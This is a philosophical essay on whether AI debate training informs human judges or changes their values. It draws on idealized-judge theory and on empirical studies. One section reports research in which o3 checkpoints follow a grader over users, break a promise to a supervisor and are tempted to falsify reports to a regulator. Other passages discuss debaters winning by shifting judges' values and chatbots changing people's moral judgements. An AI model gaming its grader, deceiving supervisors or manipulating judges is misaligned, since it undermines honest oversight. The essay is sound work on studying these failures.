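A doesn't need to care about X itself under these conditions. Suppose she has no interest in gardening but would want to take it up if she knew what a summer of it was like. On a calm evening, she would probably count that fact in favour of gardening. She would not count the fact that she would also want to take it up after being hypnotized. The test therefore excludes hypnosis without a list of forbidden methods. It also suggests an answer to Enoch, because the reason to consult an informed version of A is that A herself cares what that version would want.

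Sobel would rather base people's reasons on their desires without also letting their concerns determine what counts as sound deliberation. He criticises Williams for arguing that sound deliberation requires knowing the facts because every rational person wants to be correctly informed. Even if every rational person wanted to look at great works of art, Sobel says, sound deliberation would not have to take place in front of them. He thinks Rosati's proposal is better than Williams's because it relies only on a person's concerns about which kinds of deliberation have authority, but he would still prefer to leave people's concerns out of the standard.

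The test has more trouble with prejudice. Suppose a landlord refuses to rent flats to members of a local minority. If he knew the families and understood what it is like for them to be refused, he would want his actual self to rent to them. A friend tells him this when he is calm, sober and well rested. He answers that people who spend time with that group always go soft, and that he doesn't care what he would want if he had gone soft too. He is still prejudiced under those conditions, so his informed self's wish fails the test.

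This isn't necessarily a problem for Rosati, whose subject is what is good for a person, since renting to the families might do nothing for the landlord's good. But her account would be a terrible test of moral correctness, because the families have the most at stake and the landlord could veto any verdict in their favour.

We could require that people under ordinary optimal conditions be free of prejudice, but that would be a further idealization. If the landlord has to accept it, he will refuse again. If his acceptance isn't required, we have decided for ourselves that prejudice disqualifies a judge, and the verdict no longer gets its authority from his acceptance.

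Rosati's wording also lets people choose when to defer to their informed selves. It requires A to care about the fact that she would want a particular thing, so the landlord can defer to his informed self about boilers and ignore him about tenants. He couldn't do this if he had to accept a method before he knew its results. But he would then be bound by whatever the method produced, and people sometimes have good grounds for rejecting a method because of its results. Developers who wanted users to accept the verdicts of AI debates would also have to choose between letting users accept verdicts case by case and asking them to commit to the method in advance.

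Such a test may not even achieve its purpose. *The new internalism about prudential value* (2024) argues that existing views of this type don't rule out people being alienated from what is good for them.

### Too many ideal selves

Rosati's test requires a person to have a view about which conditions matter. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there are many ways to idealize someone and that nothing outside our own choices settles which is right.

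He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot that has the goal of maximizing paperclips written into a particular part of its program. We can easily say what it would mean to make Clippy better informed without changing its values, because we can check that the goal is still there. But we don't need an idealized Clippy to find out what Clippy values, since we can read the program. People have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, with no particular part that specifies their values, and idealizing them is meant to turn the tangle into coherent values. We can't require the process to preserve a person's values if those values are whatever the process produces.

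Carlsmith then imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce around tiny mirror-like machines. It can't explain the appeal to him. It says the patterns are a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and the being warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. The being may see something precious that he can't, or it may have become an alien whose wishes have nothing to do with him.

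A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may call it brainwashing, but after reading it he would call it an insight. One suggested test is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its message was. But people become attached to whatever home town they have, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. The test might also fail to rule out the novel, which could work only because of what it says.

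We could try to choose an idealization without consulting the person's attitudes. Carlsmith's favourite candidate is full information, since a fully informed person has nothing left to learn about the world. But the order in which people learn things may affect what they end up valuing, and more facts won't necessarily settle a conflict between two things they want for their own sake. Theorists often add that the judge should be calm, empathetic or vividly imaginative. But if there is no independent truth about value, preferring a calm judge to an excited one is itself a value judgement.

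Another approach, close to Rosati's, is to use the person's present views about how to idealize. These views may conflict too, and it is unclear why a desire about one's desires should outrank other desires. On this approach, no one could be wrong about which idealization to use, which is also a problem.

Consulting the person's idealized views instead is circular, because we first need to know how to idealize her. Requiring her to endorse the process after going through it doesn't help much, since a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well endorse the brainwashing. There is also no obvious place to stop checking. If ten copies of you thinking for a thousand years seem trustworthy, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years would seem more so.

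Carlsmith concludes that we have to choose how much authority to give each possible self, and that in choosing we partly create our values. A friend of his worried that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self, but he still finds ideal selves useful as advisors. He likes to imagine one as a ghost that can travel anywhere in space and time and see what his actions really do, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts the ghost partly because it is so like him, and he trusts it less as he imagines it becoming more powerful.

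This is a good reason to keep the judge close to the actual person, but it doesn't make all idealizations equally doubtful. Carlsmith allows that different ideal selves may agree about a lot. For example, none of the ones he finds plausible wants to spend its life eating bricks. He also thinks that information can correct mistakes about means. A man might try to make his puppy happy, for instance, without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. Carlsmith suspects that idealization is appealing partly because of simple cases like this one.

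The conclusion is harder to accept when applied to moral correctness. The landlord can also choose his advisors, and he may choose ones who share his prejudice. Unless this conflicts with something else he values, he hasn't made a mistake by his own standards. Carlsmith accepts that, on a view like this, someone could be perfectly coherent and still have terrible values.

### Only what people actually agree on

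If we can't choose an idealization without making a value judgement, we might try to do without one. Gilbert Harman's theory does this for morality. Harman wrote in 1975, in a line that Southwood quotes, that "morality arises when a group of people reach an implicit agreement". As Suikkanen describes the theory, the group must include at least the person who acts and the people who evaluate the act. The formula is roughly this:

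*An act is wrong if and only if the person who does it and the people who evaluate it have an actual implicit agreement that forbids it.*

The right-hand side contains no "would", so the theory can't commit the conditional fallacy. Enoch's challenge to explain the idealization doesn't arise either. It is also easy to see why people should care about a morality they have already accepted.

Suikkanen objects that people don't agree about abortion, so if right and wrong depend on an actual agreement, abortion is neither right nor wrong. Most people on either side would find that unacceptable, since each side thinks the other is mistaken.

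Harman's theory is least useful where people disagree, which is where they most want a standard. A defender could reply that smaller groups do agree about abortion, so it may be wrong relative to one group's agreement and permissible relative to another's. But this doesn't help when a woman has an abortion and a neighbour from another group condemns it, because the two of them have no agreement about abortion. On Harman's theory, the neighbour's criticism therefore can't be correct. Neither can the woman's belief that she did nothing wrong, unless she means only that no agreement forbids it.

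Southwood calls theories of actual agreement a "non-starter". His argument is short:

1. Without strict requirements on who takes part in the agreement, and on how rational, informed and well motivated they are, morality would be arbitrary and inconsistent.
2. No actual agreement meets such strict requirements.
3. So if morality depends on an actual agreement that meets them, no act is wrong. The only moral truths left are trivial ones, such as that an act is permissible because nothing is forbidden.

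The second step depends on how strict the requirements are. Courts often refuse to enforce contracts that involve threats or fraud, but they don't require both parties to be perfectly rational. A contractualist could count any actual agreement that people reached without threats or lies, and some agreements would meet that standard.

But suppose all the landlords in a town freely and honestly agree not to rent to families from the minority. Their agreement passes the test unless we require them to include those families, and if the families take part, there will probably be no agreement. The theorist must either let the landlords' agreement stand or face the abortion problem again. She must also justify her choice of requirements, so a milder form of Enoch's challenge still applies.

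### How much to idealize

The landlord's case shows the advantages and disadvantages of each degree of idealization. Suppose he refuses the families both because he falsely believes they would damage his flats and because he dislikes them.

| Degree of idealization | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | The verdict is certainly his own. | His false belief counts as much as anything he knows. |
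| Correct beliefs about how to get what he already wants | He learns that the flats would be safe, and his aims stay the same. | If he wants to avoid the families for its own sake, he still refuses. |
| An accurate grasp of the options, including what they are like to live with | He responds to the real families and not to ones he has imagined. | He may acquire new concerns, and it is hard to tell these from better understanding. |
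| Any idealization that he would accept on calm reflection | The verdict has his authority behind it. | He can reject whatever would correct his prejudice. |
| Full information and unlimited reflection | He has the best chance of noticing mistakes that his whole community shares. | He may become a stranger to himself, and different ways of idealizing him may give different verdicts. |

There is a strong case for idealizing the landlord only slightly if we want to know what he values, since his dislike of the families is part of the answer. But to learn how he ought to treat them, we have to idealize him enough that the dislike could be corrected. Even full information might not remove it, because the dislike need not rest on a factual mistake.

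An AI debate would mix these degrees of idealization. A debater who wanted the landlord's vote might show him repair records, then a film about a family looking for a home, and then remark that decent people don't think as he does. The records would correct a false belief. The film might help him understand what it is like to be turned away, or give him a sympathy he had never felt, or both. The remark might work only by making him ashamed. If he then voted for the families, we couldn't tell from his vote alone which of these had changed his mind.

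## What debate training learns from its judge

If the landlord judged that debate during a training run, the developers would record his vote and nothing about how he reached it.

The same goes for the model that learns to predict such votes and replaces people in most debates. Irving and colleagues suggest checking this predictor by showing the same debate to it and to a person, then comparing their verdicts. The test is sensible, but the person has also seen the debate, so a predictor could pass every time and still be a bad guide to what that person would have said before seeing it. Whether this is a fault depends on what we take the verdict to be evidence of.

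### Three readings of a verdict

Irving and Askell observe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that every method of aligning AI is also a proposed definition of what it means to be aligned. If we take debate as a definition of moral correctness as well, we get the *constitutive reading*:

*An answer is morally correct if and only if, and just because, the judge would favour it after a proper debate.*

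The *evidential reading* treats the judge more like a measuring instrument:

*If the judge favours an answer after a proper debate, the answer is probably correct, but the judge's vote isn't what makes it correct.*

The *representative reading* makes no claim about correctness:

*If the judge favours an answer after a proper debate, the answer fits what a given group of people value.*

The constitutive reading is an idealized-judge theory, so the conditional fallacy applies to it. Suppose a debate gives the judge a concern that nobody had before. The theory then implies that what is right for everyone depends on this new concern. If that result is wrong, the standard itself is wrong, because the theory leaves no separate fact about what is right that the verdict could have mismeasured. A defender could reply that a proper debate doesn't create new concerns, but would then need to explain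 what makes a debate proper without first deciding which verdicts are right.

On the evidential reading, a change in the judge is bad only if it makes her less reliable. Some changes make her more reliable, just as charging a watch's battery helps it keep time. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the judges became more accurate about technology because the debate changed their minds.

The safety argument by Buhl and colleagues depends on a reading of this kind, applied to technical questions. They imagine a process called M that would put every path through the tree of possible arguments to a judge. Running M would take far too much work, but they hypothesize that its answers would mostly be true, and they want debate to reach the same answers with much less work. This can succeed only if people don't make too many systematic errors about reality and the model that simulates them doesn't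 make too many systematic errors about the people. Random errors matter less because they should average out over many debates.

In mathematics, developers can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers. Where no one can verify the answers, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that the verdicts look roughly reasonable and show no familiar bias, but they admit this could miss unknown biases. Moral questions are at least as hard to check. Developers would have no answer key for checking whether the judge who came to care more about chickens had become more or less reliable.

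On the representative reading, a judge who has changed may no longer represent the right people. Suppose a family sends one of its members to find out whether a house would suit them. She comes back in love with the garden, although nobody in the family, including her, had ever cared about gardens. Even if she is right that the garden is wonderful, the family can no longer rely on her enthusiasm to judge whether the house would suit them.

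These readings call for different improvements. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists both biased judgement and "plural and contested values" among the bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Correcting a bias should make a judge more reliable, but it doesn't tell us whose values she should represent when people disagree. It can even make her less representative. Before the debate, the landlord may represent the other landlords in his town very well but be a terrible guide to how they should treat the families. Afterwards, the opposite may be true. Developers who haven't chosen a reading can't say whether the debate improved him.

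### From the people who judge to the people who ask

Debate training has one advantage over most idealized-judge theories. Firth's ideal observer and Railton's A+ are hypothetical, so philosophers have to guess what they would favour. Debate judges actually hear the arguments and vote, so every verdict in the training data comes from a case in which the condition of Wright's provisional equation holds.

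But the equation doesn't cover the system's users, who haven't heard the debates. Developers already worry about distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is later used in, but they usually have in mind new kinds of questions or tasks. Here the shift can come from a different person asking the same question.

Irving and colleagues mention that the finished system could simulate a debate before answering. Buhl and colleagues propose holding debates about the system's answers for as long as it is in use, and regularly retraining it on the results. Both measures could help keep the answers close to what a judge would favour, but neither makes the user more like the judge.

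This is harmless when the judge has only learned a fact. Expedited passport service takes two weeks whether or not you have heard anyone argue about it, and you can use that information without knowing how the judge learned it. But if the judge has acquired a new concern, the system can give you an answer that follows from a concern you don't have.

### One vote for different reasons

A simple calculation shows how much a vote can hide. Suppose a city is deciding whether to require cyclists to wear helmets, and the judge of a debate about it scores the policy like this:

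*score = w × benefit − (1 − w) × loss of autonomy*

The benefit is the good the policy would do, and the loss of autonomy is how much it would limit people's freedom to decide for themselves. The number w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the judge gives to the benefit. She supports the policy if the score is above zero.

Before the debate, her w is 0.4, and she puts the benefit at 0.5 and the loss of autonomy at 0.4. The score is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.04, so she opposes the policy.

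In one possible debate, a debater shows her that helmets prevent many more injuries than she thought. She corrects the benefit to 0.8, the score becomes 0.32 − 0.24 = +0.08, and she votes for the policy. In another, she learns nothing new about helmets, but a debater speaks so movingly about safety that her w rises to 0.5. The score becomes 0.25 − 0.20 = +0.05, and she again votes for the policy.

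The table adds two more possibilities. The loss of autonomy is 0.4 throughout.

| What the debate does | w | Benefit | Score | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debate yet | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.04 | Against |
| Corrects the benefit | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.08 | For |
| Moves the weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.05 | For |
| Corrects the benefit by less | 0.4 | 0.725 | +0.05 | For |
| Changes both a little | 0.43 | 0.55 | about +0.01 | For |

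Training uses only the last column, so the developers can't tell a corrected judge from one whose values have changed. Asking the judge how strongly she favours the policy wouldn't be enough, because a smaller correction to the benefit produces exactly the same score as the change in weight. In the last row, it took both changes to change her vote, so it isn't clear which one was responsible. The score would have been −0.02 if only the benefit had changed, and about −0.01 if only the weight had changed.

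The debaters have no reason to prefer correcting her estimate to changing her values. To win the vote, a debater has to raise either her estimate of the benefit above 0.6 or her w above about 0.44. If helmets prevent many injuries, the easiest way to win may be to show her the evidence. If they don't, changing her values may be the only way to win without saying anything false. It may be harder to lie than to refute a lie, as Irving and colleagues hope, but in this case there is no lie to refute. The opposing debater could speak just as movingly about freedom, so her final w might depend on which of them was the better speaker.

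The change in weight also affects what the system learns about other policies. At w = 0.4, the judge favours a policy only if its benefit is more than 1.5 times the loss of autonomy. At w = 0.5, the benefit only has to exceed the loss. Suppose a user whose w is 0.4 asks about a curfew for teenagers, and everyone agrees that its benefit is 0.6 and the loss of autonomy is 0.5. The curfew scores −0.06 by the user's values and +0.05 by those of a judge with w = 0.5. A system that has learned from many such judges will recommend the curfew, which the user would reject even if they knew all the facts.

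If the judge is meant to represent people whose w is 0.4, developers would want to keep the correction to the benefit and disregard the change in weight. On the evidential reading, whether to keep the new weight depends on whether it is closer to the right one than the old weight, and she may have been undervaluing safety all along. On the constitutive reading, the right weight is whatever she has after a proper debate, so the answer depends on which of these debates was proper.

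Real judges don't have a number in their heads that we could read before and after a debate. Irving and Askell also point out that people's values are too entangled with facts for us to separate the two cleanly when we model them. For example, a judge who lowers her estimate of "loss of autonomy" may have learned that most cyclists already wear helmets, or she may have stopped thinking that this kind of freedom is worth much, and she might not know which it was.

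A judge may vote for reasons unrelated to the question. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, a post about extremely capable debaters, gives the example of a debate about 2 + 2. Alice answers 4. Bob ignores the question, describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues that rewarding him would be best for the world. A judge who cares mainly about consequences might vote for Bob.

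One commenter objects that the judge can use Bob's plan whoever wins, so she may as well vote for the correct answer. That removes one reason to vote for Bob, but the post relies on another. Her vote trains the system, and she may want it to volunteer more such plans. The post grants that the problem mostly disappears in practice if the judge chooses from a short list of answers. But even in the vote on helmets, a judge could favour the policy because she wants to encourage AI systems that care about safety, and her vote would still be labelled "for".

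### Two copies of the same person

When a judge's verdicts before and after a debate differ, we have to decide which to trust. David Krueger, an AI researcher, raised this question in a comment on the post *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y*. He signs only as David, but the comment explains the purpose of a conference session described in the post, which gives his full name.

Krueger imagines two copies of himself facing the same decision. Copy A has help from AI systems and copy B does not, and they decide differently. Krueger says he is "more ready to trust B", because he worries that the AI systems may have had an undesirable influence on A.

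He regards debate and similar methods as ways to speed up a decision process we already trust, such as one person thinking for as long as they like. The AI system should reach in seconds the decision that this person would reach after billions of years. No one can wait that long to see whether the two decisions match. Developers can compare them on questions that people can settle quickly, then hope that they also match on harder ones.

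Krueger's preference for B is reasonable if all we know is that the copies disagree and that AI systems had a chance to manipulate one of them, but it can't be right in general. If copy A voted for the helmet policy because A had seen better injury figures, B would presumably agree after seeing the same figures. If A had instead come to weigh the considerations differently, B could learn every fact A had learned and still oppose the policy. We have reason to think A no longer speaks for B only in this second case.

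B is also a less stable point of comparison than he seems, because his values would probably change too if he thought about a question for billions of years. Carlsmith's doubts about ideal selves would then apply to him. A better reason to be suspicious of A is that training rewards AI debaters for changing people's minds. B's thoughts may lead him to strange conclusions, but nobody has selected them for their power to persuade him.

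A reply in the same discussion compares the human to a chief executive with AI advisers. On this view, A should do at least as well as B because A can ignore all the advice. This is true of advice that A can recognise as bad. But advice that has changed what A cares about will seem good to A, so A will not want to ignore it.

At the session, Krueger wanted to assume that human values had already been defined and ask only whether debate could find out what they were. According to the post, we probably can't separate these questions. Suppose we define people's values as the answers they would give after thousands of years of reflection. An AI system could trick them into giving certain answers, so the definition has to rule out trickery. That requires defining trickery, and anyone who could do so would already have solved much of the problem of designing a safe debate.

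The worked example supports the post's argument. To test whether debate had found the judge's values, we would need to know whether the change in her weight from 0.4 to 0.5 revealed her values or replaced them. A definition that settled this would have to distinguish good influences from bad ones.

### What counts as the judge's error

Irving has proposed a way for debate to tolerate judges who are sometimes wrong. He treats debate as a shortcut through a huge computation, like Buhl and colleagues' process M. In a comment, he says we would then need to show that the full computation would give safe results, even with small disturbances, and that training on debates would produce one of those results. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may itself give wrong results, and then it doesn't help that training reproduces them.

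His model from 2025 treats the judge as an oracle, a fixed source of answers that the computation can consult. We can write it as

*H: X → ΔY,*

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over the answers. In other words, each question has a fixed probability of getting each answer. This allows the judge to be inconsistent, since you can put the same question to her many times and look at the overall pattern. The more serious errors are the ones she makes consistently. Irving supposes that she is wrong about at most a small share ε of the questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

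Alice argues that some claim is true, and Bob argues against her. An extra rule then lets Bob replace up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers with any answers he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that would survive any set of errors in up to that fraction of the answers.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, he overrules it and wins. If she has 101 separate answers, each enough to prove her claim, he can't overrule them all.

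This makes debate safer only if the judge is rarely wrong about the questions that come up in debates. She could be right about 99% of the questions people normally ask, and the debaters could still steer every debate towards the other 1%. There is some reason to expect this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about using AI agents for safety research, warns that optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

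Developers can at least see which questions their trained debaters put to the judge. Measuring ε is harder when nobody knows the right answers, but developers could compare the judge's answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time.

The model also assumes that the judge's answers don't depend on what she has already heard. A commenter on Krueger's thought experiment describes a different sort of judge, whose brain contains a hidden state that affects each answer and that also changes each time she answers. If s is her state before question x, then

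*H(s, x) = (s′, y),*

where y is her answer and s′ is the state she will be in for the next question. The commenter suggests that philosophical reflection may work like this. So may a debate about values, since what a judge thinks of the helmet policy may depend on how much she has just heard about safety.

For this kind of judge, we can't say how large ε is until we choose what to compare her answers with. Suppose the city has 100 policies to consider, and for 20 of them the benefit is between 1 and 1.5 times the loss of autonomy. The judge knows all the relevant facts. She starts with a w of 0.4, so she would reject these 20. After some debates her w is 0.5, so she would favour all 20. Her answers on the other 80 stay the same.

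By the values she started with, she is now wrong about 20% of the policies. By her current values, she makes no errors, and her earlier self was wrong about 20%. If the correct weight is 0.45, whatever she thinks, the dividing line is a benefit of about 1.22 times the loss. In that case, her earlier self was wrong to reject the policies above that line, and she is now wrong to favour the ones below it.

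The evidential reading gives "error" a clear meaning, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the judge. Irving's model therefore suits factual questions well, even if hearing the debate makes the judge somewhat more or less accurate. On the representative reading, an error is a departure from what the group values, and developers have to decide when to find out what that is. The model doesn't apply on the constitutive reading. If an answer is correct because the judge favours it after a proper debate, she can't be wrong after one, so ε is zero and Bob has no errors to correct.

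Judges may also change over longer periods than a single debate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers raters whose thinking has deteriorated, and argues that training on their approval would produce systems that increasingly reward the conditions that make their oversight poor. If something like this happened to debate judges, each generation of AI systems would learn from people whom the previous generation had affected. Comparing a judge before and after one debate wouldn't reveal the problem, because she would have changed before the debate began.

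### Learning to satisfy the grader

A system trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to seek favourable verdicts as well as learning the judge's standards. Developers would find this hard to notice, because a system that does whatever scores well behaves the same as one that does what they intended, as long as the scores reward the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to tell such systems apart by changing what they believed about their grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the work with OpenAI. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains the method in detail:

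1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks according to which the grader rewards a certain feature of computer code, while users prefer the opposite.
3. Train the other copy on similar documents with these preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often their code has the feature.

If f is the feature and R is how often it appears, the measure is

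*grader gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f).*

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the users. The documents have to describe both parties because, in early tests with documents about only one, models inferred that the other wanted the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell whose preference the models were following.

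The features were style choices with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotes. Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. These versions often sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, and on average did so more as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between users and the leadership, or between either of them and an invented EU law, the difference in how often the models sided with each changed much less.

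Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't complete its task without it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
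|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

The researchers' method faces a version of the conditional fallacy. They want to know what the original model would do if it had a different belief, so they train it further to give it that belief. As they acknowledge, this produces a new model, but their conclusions are about the original. The training documents seem to have changed more than the intended beliefs. The early version broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. Since this affected both copies, the difference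 between them is better evidence than either percentage alone. Developers can copy a model as often as they like, whereas Krueger could only imagine two copies of himself.

The main evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so other systems might behave differently. But Højmark and colleagues found that grader gaps grew in two other models after Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks in a way that taught them to cheat on the tests. The average gap on one feature rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

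None of these experiments involved a human judge or a debate. But debate training also rewards a system for a grader's approval, and a predictor of human votes is an automated grader. A system that learned to optimize for the verdict might correctly estimate that the user who asks about the curfew has a w of 0.4, but still recommend the curfew because it predicts that a judge would end the debate with a w of 0.5. More information about the user wouldn't help, because the system would already have an accurate estimate of the user's values and would be optimizing for the verdict instead.

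Højmark and colleagues also warn that a system of this kind has nothing to guide it when there is no grader whose approval it could seek. It might keep acting as if a judge were listening, or it might do something that no judge ever rewarded, and the developers couldn't predict which from the verdicts in training.

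## Whether debate informs judges or changes what they value

In the helmet example, a moving speech raised the judge's w from 0.4 to 0.5. So far, researchers have studied only indirectly whether debates do this to real people. They have tested AI debate with human judges, but on factual questions. They have also tested whether chatbots change people's moral and political views, but without a second system arguing back.

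### Debates with a known answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether a debate moved the judges toward it. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments, with 507 people in all, on ten topics such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of organs. One of these was the experiment in which debate helped people pick out true statements about technology. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The table shows how often people chose the true statement in each version.

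| Who decided | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One judge who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge who heard a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge who read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A group by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A group by votes weighted for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first row and the last two rows are statistically significant, but part of the gain in the first row may be luck. Those judges started well below 50%, and a group that starts low by chance tends to rise afterward.

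The third row matters most for whether debate changes what judges value, because it tests whether a debate affects cases that nobody debated. Suppose a judge learns from a debate that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. She can infer that such aircraft existed, which should help her with a question about whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions like this one, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy on the related questions was not reliably better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%; p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). It was about the same as accuracy on the debated questions themselves, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so the experiment was too small to show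 whether anything carried over.

Carro and colleagues calculated the group votes by combining the answers of people who had judged individually. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 65% of the time. People who discussed the debate in small groups did no better afterward, scoring 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

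Voting would not protect against a change in values that most of the judges shared. Suppose a debate about safety raises w in 70% of the people who hear it. People whose w has risen would then be the majority in about 78% of three-person panels, so a panel's verdict would reflect the change more often than a single judge's. Carro and colleagues saw something similar with AI judges that held false beliefs. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges who were right but outnumbered switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong and outnumbered switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

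Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a topic on which people's factual beliefs are linked to their politics. They asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and the judge could question them. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct in about half the sessions.

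Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was largest for judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after hearing one adviser. The paper reports this gap as a 15.2% improvement, but these judges' gain from debate itself was 6.9 points. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their single-adviser sessions and 8.6% of their debates. For sceptics, debate's advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

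Judges from both camps gained about seven points from debate, which is consistent with the debates having informed them. But the experiment didn't measure what they valued. A judge can learn that home-made cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones and still think that nobody should have to wear either.

These experiments are good evidence that debate can inform people, although Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and had no domain experts check them. The experiments can't show whether a debate that informs its judges also changes their priorities. Research plans also tend to omit this question. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists "moral blind spots" among the errors of human judges, but it assumes that an AI system's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory. On this evidential reading, a judge whose values change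 is either correcting an error or making one.

### Moral questions and an AI judge

Several of the same researchers had already run debates without an answer key. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether advanced AI is a threat to humanity. They kept the 145 on which four language models each gave stable answers. The four models then debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

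Nobody could measure accuracy here, so Carro and colleagues looked at consistency. In one format, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different debaters and with the arguments in different orders. On average, it chose the same side 84.5% of the time. They suggest that the judge's prior views played a substantial role. That may be right, but they did not ask the judge for its view before the debates. The verdicts may also have been consistent because one side was easier to defend on some of the dilemmas.

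Some influences on the verdict had nothing to do with facts or values. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. When debaters read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them, they often chose to defend the side that judge would like. A debater who does this doesn't need to change the judge's priorities and may not tell the judge anything new.

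These results are hard to extend to people. If a language model keeps its first view through 24 verdicts, that shows how the model responds to arguments, but not how firmly a human judge would hold her priorities. The model also doesn't represent any group, so its verdicts can't show whether debate would lead a judge to stop representing her group's values. Carro and colleagues list the absence of human judges as a limitation, and say it matters particularly in subjective domains.

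### Chatbots that change moral judgements

Unlike these debates, experiments on ordinary conversation have used human participants and moral questions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a chatbot that talked about something non-moral.

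When the persuasive chatbot argued for a stricter view, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings hardly moved after the neutral conversations. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing, so asking debate judges whether a debater had influenced them probably wouldn't help much.

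The size of these effects is uncertain because the chatbot always argued high ratings down and low ratings up. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, even without any persuasion. The scenarios in the neutral condition wouldn't show this drift because their average ratings started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but having the chatbot push some of the high ratings higher would have been more convincing.

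Despite the title, the experiment measured verdicts on particular cases, not the values behind them. A participant who became more lenient about the manager may have begun to value family loyalty more, or she may have decided that the relative would probably improve with training. The chatbot had much less effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the same acts, which is some reason to doubt that it changed their general moral outlook.

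Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closer to measuring priorities. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from overall outcomes. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of them and gave their own verdict on each. In every dilemma, somebody could do something harmful. In ten of them the harm would bring about a greater good, and in the other ten it would not. If R₁ is the share of cases in which a person rejects the harm when it serves a greater good, and R₀ the share when it does not, the standard formulas for this method are

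*U = R₀ − R₁*

*D = R₁ / (1 − U).*

U is the person's utilitarian inclination, or how much her answers depend on whether the harm does any good. D is her deontological inclination, or how often she rejects harm when the outcome doesn't determine her answer. Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases where it does no good, and in five of the ten where it does, has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83.

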